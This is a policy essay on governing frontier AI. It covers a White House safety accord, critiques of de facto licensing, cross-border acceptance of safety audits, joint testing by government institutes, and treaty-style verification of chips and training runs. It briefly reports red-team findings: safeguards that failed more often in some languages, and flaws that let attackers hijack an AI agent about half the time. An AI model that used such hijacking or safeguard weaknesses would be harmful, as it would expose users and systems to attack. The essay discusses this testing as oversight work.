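The administration next turned from individual models to the companies that make them. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists SpaceX as xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards.

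In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It soon told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The accord itself had no deadlines. On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

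| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet as a committee and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

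The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This kind of failure led to the attack on Hugging Face.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois begins to require audits. But they have committed only to hiring an auditor by December 31, with no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could comply by signing a contract for a narrow review. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. A useful accord would therefore need terms on what the auditor can see, which standard it applies and who reads the results. Those terms would matter even more if the White House gave the accord legal force, which it has considered doing, according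 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration says it has no licensing system. Its order disclaims one, companies may refuse a review, and the White House said in June that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The administration presents the reviews as cooperation on a few models with unusual hacking abilities. OpenAI also described its limited release as voluntary.

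Critics with very different politics reject this account. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, even though no single step created one. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After the letter to Anthropic, every developer knew what might follow if it refused a request. The article gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. No published rule would prevent this.

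Londoño had become much more critical by July. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the process a licensing system in disguise. It says the process is possibly worse than an "FDA for AI", which Cato also opposes, because a formal agency would at least have to base its decisions on technical grounds, explain them and answer to Congress. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" looked likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

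These critics disagree about what should replace the process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily, with safeguards against abuse. Cato wants narrow rules covering only significant risks. Both say the current process lacks basic protections, and their agreement is more persuasive because they want such different things.

The two cases from June differ in law. The letter to Anthropic legally required the company to get an export licence before letting foreigners use its models. It did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, although in practice it stopped the company from doing so. OpenAI needed no licence and could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did, because the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline.

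The evidence does not fully support Londoño's conclusion that companies that refuse the government's tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. If both this and Sacks's account are correct, Anthropic's refusal to withdraw or change a model after a complaint led to the letter. Taking part in a review did not protect the company, which makes the process harder to predict than one that punishes only companies that refuse to take part.

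"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated the models with the strongest hacking skills in June and July 2026. It would be misleading for the many weaker models that companies release without federal review. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it still describes the process under the framework, because the framework is secret. Google, for example, gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, but this alone does not show that officials could have stopped the release.

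### What a lawful licence would add

A licence set up by Congress could give officials at least as much power over a release as they had in June. The main difference would be how they had to use that power.

| Protection | Under a lawful licence | In the 2026 process |
|---|---|---|
| Public criteria | Published rules on which models need permission and what they must show | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
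| Reasons | A written decision that cites evidence | According to Anthropic, a letter without details and evidence given only verbally |
| Deadlines | A date for the decision and an end date for any restriction | Up to 30 days for early access, but no announced end date for the export controls or the limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| Appeal | An independent hearing, then a court | Private talks with officials, and no enforceable rights under the order |

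The administration could supply some of these protections without Congress. It could publish the framework without the benchmark, let CAISI resume its public reports, and give companies written reasons whenever it asks them for a delay. But a later president could withdraw these protections, and companies could not easily enforce them. Congress would have to create a firm right of appeal, as the FRONTIER Act would for emergency orders.

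An appeal might have come too late to help Anthropic, since the controls lasted only 18 days. The duty to give reasons could have made more difference. Anthropic published its comparison with other models after the government had acted. If officials had been required to write down what Fable could do that other public models could not, they would have had to make that comparison before sending the letter.

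## Accepting and sharing safety tests across borders

In 2026, American officials reviewed models that people use all over the world, but no other government had a right to see the findings. A government without access to them can test the models itself, trust a review it has not seen, or agree with other governments to share the work.

Sharing audits saves a great deal of work. Suppose six developers each release four models a year in ten countries. If every country insists on its own audit, auditors must do 6 × 4 × 10 = 240 audits a year. If all ten accept the same audit of each model, 24 are enough. Each country that insists on its own adds another 24, so if eight countries share audits and two refuse, the total is 72.

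Saving staff time matters more than saving money. An audit that takes six people two months uses one person-year of work. At that rate, 240 audits would occupy, for a year, most of the few hundred specialists who were evaluating frontier models in early 2026.

Repeating a check can still be worthwhile. Volkswagen's emissions cheating was discovered in the United States, which did not accept European approvals. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road, and American regulators pressed the company to explain the results. If one approval had counted everywhere, fewer officials would have had a reason to question the company. Having two teams from different countries audit each release would take 48 audits a year, a fifth of the work of auditing each release ten times.

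### What countries can agree to accept

Countries can cooperate to three different degrees:

- With common test methods, each country still tests Heron, but they all do it the same way and can compare their results.
- With acceptance of results, France takes an American finding that Heron helped an amateur attacker in 3 of 200 attempts, then decides for itself whether that is safe enough.
- With acceptance of approval, France lets Heron go on sale because the United States has approved it.

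Countries can reduce the number of audits by accepting each other's test results, and each government can still set its own limits. Accepting each other's approvals saves the most work, but the countries must first agree on how much risk is acceptable. Common test methods do not reduce the number of audits by themselves.

Countries have few approvals of language models to accept from one another. The United States and the European Union do not license models, and China's filing system tests for political content that other governments do not want to regulate. Sharing test results is therefore the more realistic aim. The EU's AI Act lets foreign bodies assess "high-risk" systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it has no similar clause for general-purpose models.

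### Four arrangements that already work

Common Criteria is a set of international standards for checking the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. About 30 countries belong to an arrangement for accepting one another's certificates. The maker first writes a "security target", which states what the product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory tests the product against this document. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Only some members issue certificates, and experts from other members check how they do it.

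Since 2014, members have generally had to accept one another's certificates only up to the second of seven levels of scrutiny. They accept certificates up to the fourth level if countries and companies have jointly written the requirements for that type of product. A member can also refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

A certificate is only as useful as its security target. In 2002, Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth level, but the requirements assumed that users were not hostile and that attacks would be casual. Microsoft kept fixing serious flaws in it for years. An audit of Heron that assumed well-meaning users would similarly mislead any country that accepted it.

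The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets a manufacturer satisfy regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States with one audit of its factory and quality system. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have recognised.
2. The auditors check the company against an international standard and each country's additional rules.
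3. They grade each failing from 1 to 5 and send their report to the regulators.
4. Each regulator decides what to do about it.

The auditors return every year. If they find fraud or a serious threat to public health, they must alert the regulators within five working days. Canada requires many manufacturers to use the programme. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the audit in place of a routine inspection, but still inspects when it suspects a problem. All five regulators keep their power to approve or reject a device. The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, so the regulators need to supervise the auditing organisations closely.

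This could work for AI because countries would not have to agree on everything. An audit of Heron could have a common part on cyberattacks and the security of the weights, with additional tests for each country's laws and languages.

Road vehicles have the most complete system. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, countries write joint technical rules for parts such as brakes and headlamps, and each country chooses which to apply. A manufacturer takes a headlamp to one national authority, which has it tested and checks that the factory can keep making it to the same design. Once approved, the headlamp carries a mark with an E and a number for the approving country, and other countries that apply the rule must accept it. If one of them finds that headlamps on sale do not match the approved design, it tells the authority that approved them and can stop sales until the problem is fixed.

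The members include most of Europe, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks some of them afterwards, so there is no official approval for other countries to accept. The same difficulty would arise with AI as long as American developers need no approval at home. Manufacturers seeking approval can also choose their authority, and may prefer a lenient one. A system for accepting approvals therefore needs checks on the authorities as well as the companies.

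Aviation authorities rely on one another through agreements between pairs of countries or regions. Under one between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, the authority in the manufacturer's home region examines a new design in full. The other authority then "validates" the design, concentrating on new or unusual features and on points where the two sets of rules differ. It accepts most of the remaining findings and issues its own certificate. It can accept many small design changes without reviewing them.

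| Arrangement | What members accept | What each country still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Security certificates, usually at the lower levels | Whether national security requires more |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | The audit of the manufacturer | Whether to approve the device |
| 1958 vehicle agreement | Approvals under the joint rules | Which rules to apply, and whether to stop sales of faulty products |
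| Aviation agreements | Most of the home authority's findings | Whether to issue its own certificate |

### How trust broke over the 737 MAX

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European authority, EASA, validated it the same month. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down if a single sensor showed that it was climbing too steeply. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities later found that Boeing had not evaluated this software as a complete function in the documents it gave the FAA. Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA's work therefore lacked that evaluation too.

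After the second crash, on March 10, 2019, other authorities grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. China did so on March 11 and EASA on March 12. The FAA followed on March 13.

Rebuilding trust took much longer. EASA conducted its own design review and test flights, which covered more than the faulty software. The FAA cleared the aircraft on November 18, 2020. EASA waited another ten weeks and required, among other conditions, a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

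EASA could do this because it had engineers who understood the aircraft. A country without them would have had to choose between trusting the FAA again and keeping the aircraft on the ground. A government that accepts foreign audits of language models therefore still needs some testers of its own and the right to see the original evidence. It would need both before an open-weight model is released, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

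### When secrecy laws keep inspectors out

American law requires the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, to inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For years, China did not allow full inspections, arguing that audit papers might contain state secrets. A Chinese securities law that took effect in 2020 also forbade people to send such papers abroad without official permission. The PCAOB therefore could not check the audits of roughly 200 companies whose shares Americans were buying.

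In April 2020, the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, whose shares traded in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. That December, Congress passed a law to ban a company's shares from American markets if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

The United States and China reached an agreement in August 2022. The PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview the staff. It could view some sensitive personal information but not take it away. China said its own officials would pass on the documents and take part in the interviews. That autumn, more than 30 PCAOB staff spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. The inspectors chose this small sample themselves,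 so it does not give a failure rate for all Chinese audits, but it shows that they had good reason to insist on seeing the papers.

Similar laws could block foreign audits of AI. Showing a model's weights to a foreign auditor might count as an export under American rules, and China has proposed export controls on methods for training large models. Test results could also contain classified details about weapons. The 2022 agreement shows that inspectors can see secret papers under controlled conditions. But China agreed only when its companies were about to lose access to American investors, and few countries besides the United States could make a comparable threat.

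### What the network of institutes has tested

Governments have made the most progress on common test methods for AI. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten governments and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

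The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name describes the network's work fairly well, since the network develops ways to measure models but does not approve them or require members to accept one another's results.

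Members have carried out three joint testing exercises whose methods and results are public. The first, in late 2024, was a pilot for larger ones. American, British and Singaporean testers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering questions about a text it had been given.

Singapore led the second, which nine members joined. The United States did not take part. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili, Telugu and Cantonese. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to defeat the safeguards. Another language model graded the answers, and people checked its grades.

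The safeguards worked better in some languages and for some kinds of harm than for others, and the automatic grader was also less reliable in some cases. Literal translations sometimes did not match how people in a country would ask for something harmful. Kenya would therefore learn rather little from an English-language audit of Heron about how it responds to people who write in Kiswahili. A country could accept the foreign audit for most purposes and add tests in its own languages.

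The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, again without the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyberattacks. The testers concentrated on how to run such tests, because agents add choices that can change the result. One important choice is how many attempts an agent gets. If it has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is:

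1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83, or 83%

Two institutes could report 30% and 83% for the same agent on the same task, and both would be right. A country that accepts foreign results needs to know which figure it is getting.

### What Britain and America found together

The UK and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop tests jointly, and then tested unreleased models together. They published results for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

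The American and British institutes' results on o1's hacking skills show why accepting a foreign test is difficult. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model it tested solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private. Of those at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best earlier model solved 46%. Two governments that each read only one of these results would have disagreed about whether o1 was the stronger hacker.

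Neither institute need have made a mistake, since they used different tasks. The samples were also small. If the 40 American challenges are a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% margin on a score of 45% is:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percentage points

An agreement to accept results would have to specify the minimum number of tasks as well as their type.

Two institutes can also find more problems by testing the same product. In 2025, both institutes examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The American testers found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined these with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of it about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers focused on safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses. If one country had accepted the other's work instead of running its own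 tests, OpenAI might have learned of only some of these problems.

### Britain loses access, then regains it

All of these tests required the developer's permission. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access to its new Mythos 5.1 model before release. This had never happened with an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

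The likely reason emerged two weeks later, when The Next Web's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. An official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and aimed to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic said it was working with the government to give domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

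Fixing the most exposed systems first makes some sense, but it did not require keeping the model from an allied government's testers altogether. They could have looked for flaws at the same time as the Americans, as they had with ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic also had little reason to resist. In June, as the law firm HSF Kramer describes, American export controls had cut off foreign access to two of its models, and a legal technology company with staff in Canada sued over the disruption.

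The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On October 12, the British government confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, after work with the developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Bloomberg asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the access would last, and he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that he was still very confident of being able to test the latest models.

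Britain had lost access because it had no legal right to the models, not because its institute lacked skill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this missing right among ten gaps in British AI policy. It points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It also notes that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

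### Reaching developers through their customers

The government had already begun to seek legal powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the security of essential services. On October 19 it proposed an amendment on AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says that if an energy company or data centre used a model, its developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run tests and penalise it if it refused. Smith objects that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion and that Parliament had little time to examine it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers would still have to set the details through later regulations and consultation with industry.

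Britain would struggle to enforce an inspection in California if the developer or the American government resisted, but it has more control over British customers. August amendments to the same bill would let a minister order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a supplier or remove its products. The government would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order (Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). In September, ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security (Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

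Such an order would work without foreign cooperation, but it could hurt Britain more than the developer. A hospital would lose a tool it relied on, while the developer might lose only a small part of its sales. The secrecy would also make it hard for another country to learn from the decision or for the developer to correct a mistake.

### Would a law cost Britain its access?

On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent researchers to test advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. She contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, about 25,000 times as much, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

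The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to undergo such tests. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). His main worry was that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain set up a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

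Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives some idea of how serious the risk is. Compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. If the EU's binding AI law, which has no equivalent in the UK, caused the whole difference, it affected about one release in 25. Other rules, such as those on privacy, probably explain part of it.

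These figures weaken Reynolds's argument but do not refute it. The EU is a much larger market, so developers have more reason to put up with its rules. The percentages also count ordinary releases, not how readily companies show unreleased models to government testers. AISI's early access depends on goodwill, and a company could respond to a law by ending that access while keeping its products on the market.

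On the other hand, avoiding regulation does not protect a country from losing access. Britain had no such law in September 2026 and still lost access because of a decision in Washington. A British duty to test would be less likely to keep developers away if it accepted suitable American or European tests, because developers would have less extra work. Britain could then reserve its own tests for subjects the others had missed.

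The government would prefer an international agreement, which it hopes to pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. It also sees an economic opportunity in checking claims about how developers build and test AI. The Cabinet Office wants Britain to play a leading role in this work, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting such services. But British auditors will find few foreign customers if those customers' governments refuse to accept their reports.

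### What has to come before recognition

Members would need shared methods before they could recognise each other's language model audits. They would have to agree on the type and number of tasks, how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use, and who grades the answers. The audit report would also have to identify the exact model and filters tested, because a developer might use weaker filters in one country than in another.

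Countries could start by having two institutes run the same test on a stored copy of a model. If the institutes got similar results several times, each could start to accept the other's results for that test. The countries could then move on to harder tests, just as Common Criteria members accept each other's evaluations at some levels of scrutiny but not others. They would also need to keep part of each test secret, especially if ten countries relied on it.

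Private auditors would need accreditation that the other countries trusted. Otherwise, a developer could take Heron to whichever country had the weakest rules for auditors and use the result everywhere. Member countries would need to inspect one another's accreditors and be able to suspend acceptance of audits from a country that failed an inspection.

The most useful findings are often the most dangerous to share. If British testers find a way to make Heron attack a water company, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could use their report to do the same. The testers could use a protected channel to send every member a short warning immediately and the full method only to a few named specialists. The agreement should forbid the specialists to pass the method on without permission or use it for anything except defence. The developer would also need the details quickly to repair the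 model.

Britain's plans show how secrecy could divide the existing network. Telecompaper reports that the government wants to limit information sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States. If the same limit applied to findings about AI models, Britain could not use this route to share them with four of the network's ten members: Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, which has led two of the joint exercises.

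Finally, members would need a rule for conflicting test results. Suppose American testers spend three weeks trying to make Heron guide an amateur through an attack and fail, but British testers succeed. If Britain had promised to accept the American result, it would have to ignore its own evidence. Finding a danger is stronger evidence than failing to find one, so countries should accept each other's warnings more readily than each other's findings of safety.

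The British team could send the Americans its method and settings, and the Americans could repeat the attack on the same version within a few days. If they could not reproduce it, a team from another member could try. Britain should be free to restrict Heron at home in the meantime, just as members of the vehicle agreement can stop sales of a faulty part. Further tests would settle whether the attack works, but the two governments could still disagree about whether a success rate of one in 200 attempts is acceptable. An agreement to share results should therefore leave that decision to each country.

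## International bodies that could set and enforce common rules

If each country sets its own safety limits, the country with the weakest limits can put the others at risk. Heron's developer could move its training to a country with no rules and publish the weights there, and people everywhere could download them. To prevent this, governments would need common minimum rules and a way to press one another to enforce them. Accepting one another's audits isn't enough, because each government still controls only its own market.

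An international body can write a standard for governments, check whether they apply it, and tell the other members when a government doesn't. Those members can then restrict trade or travel. The body itself usually can't license or fine a company. Aviation, banking and nuclear power each have a body that works roughly like this.

### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes minimum safety standards for 193 countries. A country that departs from a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ. National authorities, rather than ICAO, license airlines and pilots. ICAO's auditors check whether each authority has the laws, staff and inspections to do this, and they publish a warning when an authority cannot oversee its airlines properly.

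Other countries impose the penalty for failing to meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, assesses foreign aviation authorities against these standards and can restrict flights by airlines from a country that fails. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's standards. Rival powers can therefore rely on the same minimum standards.

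Thailand shows how well international aviation oversight can work. In 2015, ICAO's auditors found that the Thai authority had not checked airlines properly before certifying them. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

In 2022, Russia registered hundreds of aircraft leased from foreign companies while the aircraft were still registered abroad. International rules forbid this because it makes it unclear which authority is responsible for an aircraft's safety. ICAO issued a warning, but Russia did not give way and the aircraft kept flying. Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the invasion of Ukraine, so they had little access left to withhold.

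### Finance

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, but officials from other countries review each country's laws against them and judge 11 practical results, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a "grey list" and gets a plan for fixing them. The FATF asks governments to have their banks apply extra checks to business with countries on its "black list", and in the worst cases to limit that business.

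Banks and investors also react to the lists. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing cuts the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and came off in 2022 after completing 34 tasks, which included prosecuting leaders of armed groups.

But the reviews can miss a single bad company. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank, much of it suspicious. Neither country was on the FATF's lists, and a bank employee reported the problem. This weakness would matter more in AI, because a few companies create most of the danger and a country with good laws could still overlook one of them.

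### Nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's records, and install seals and cameras. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, the board reports this to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

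At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly visited sites that countries had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples, but each country chooses whether to accept it.

The agency did well in South Africa, which dismantled its six nuclear bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. Inspectors used old operating records to work out how much uranium the country's plants had produced, compared this with the declared stock, and found no sign that any was missing. The method depended on a government that wanted to prove it had disarmed.

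In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let the inspectors see two suspected waste sites, and the agency referred the case to the UN Security Council the next year. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the false declaration, but other governments failed to stop the programme.

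### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization, modelled on the regulation of aviation and finance, that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to put common standards for AI developers and data centres into its own law and show that it could enforce them. Companies would deal with their national regulator, so their secrets could stay within the country. A country without enough inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

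Members would enforce the standards through trade:

- They would refuse imports of AI products, and of goods made with AI, if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified country.
- They would refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

A country might have to apply both rules to keep its own certificate. This requirement would help with a common problem in sanctions, where each government wants the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

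If France were certified and the United States were not, France could block Heron's chatbot and programming interface fairly easily. But if an American engineer used Heron to write the software for a car's brakes, a French customs officer could not tell by looking at the car. AI now helps write so much software that a ban on everything made with it could cover a large share of trade. A ban on the models alone would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on the United States. Neither ban would stop people from downloading open weights.

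The strength of the threat also depends on which countries belong to the organisation. The United States has no federal licensing system for the organisation to certify, and countries such as Britain already worry about losing access to American models. Members could probably pressure a small country this way, but they would struggle to pressure the United States if it were not a member.

### Two versions of an "IAEA for AI"

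Belfield proposes an agency that would monitor developers and data centres directly and might eventually send its own inspectors. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and share its benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let members sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

Belfield thinks chips are a good point of control because new ones soon make old ones uncompetitive, so a country can't rely on a stockpile. Also, few companies can make them, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

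Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, the main rival, because of mutual hostility, China's objections to chip controls and fears of spying. The promise of chips may also attract China less than it once would have. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it may buy, because it was trying to build its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thought China was probably many years behind. If so, controls could still slow China down without persuading it to accept inspections.

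In two articles on the website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) rely on the United States and China's shared interest in avoiding disaster, rather than on control of a scarce product as Belfield does. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that limits on developing and releasing frontier AI can be put in a form that outsiders can verify and audit.

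A simple example shows what that shared interest depends on. Suppose a country gains 3 points if both sides show restraint, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if only its rival races. A disaster costs each country 10 points. Its probability is zero if both show restraint, 15% if one races and 20% if both do. The country's expected results are:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
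| Country shows restraint | 3 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Country races | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A country does better to show restraint only if its rival does the same, so inspections matter because they let each side know what the other is doing. The choice also depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. If the chance of disaster from racing against a restrained rival were 5%, the country would expect 3.5 points from racing and would choose to race.

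The United States and China may also see different payoffs. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Bessent says American companies need to keep their lead, so China might refuse a deal that satisfied him.

### What rivals could check

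In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed on a number. That August they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the dispute over inspections and draws warnings for AI.

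An AI agreement might also have to start with what rivals can observe from a distance. Satellites can detect the largest data centres, and Belfield projected that a leading training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses. Smaller sites would be much harder to find.

Counting a country's chips would need more cooperation. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording every sale in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the registered chips. If 5% of the chips at a site were missing, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one missing chip. These checks would not reveal chips that never entered the registry, such as those a country had made in secret.

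A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × milliseconds for the round trip ÷ 2

A reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A late reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network may be slow. The test also fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine.

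Inspectors could use the number of chips to check a declared training run. Heron's training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, 20,000 chips would need about 174 days. If inspectors found 40,000 chips running for that whole time, they would know that half had been used for something else. They might not be able to tell whether those chips had been used to answer users' questions or to train a second model.

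| Claim | How a rival could check it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Registry, random counts, timed replies | Chips outside the registry |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | What the chips compute |
| Declared training runs | Chip numbers and running times, computing records | A second run disguised as ordinary use |
| Limits on what a model can do | Tests on the model | Other versions, copied weights, later changes |

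The last row is the furthest from being checkable. Brundage and colleagues described their highest assurance level, AAL-4, as treaty-grade, but thought it infeasible in January 2026. *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give an international agency copies of a model during training and let it order a pause. The agency could then answer many questions, but governments and companies would have to trust it with some of their most valuable secrets.

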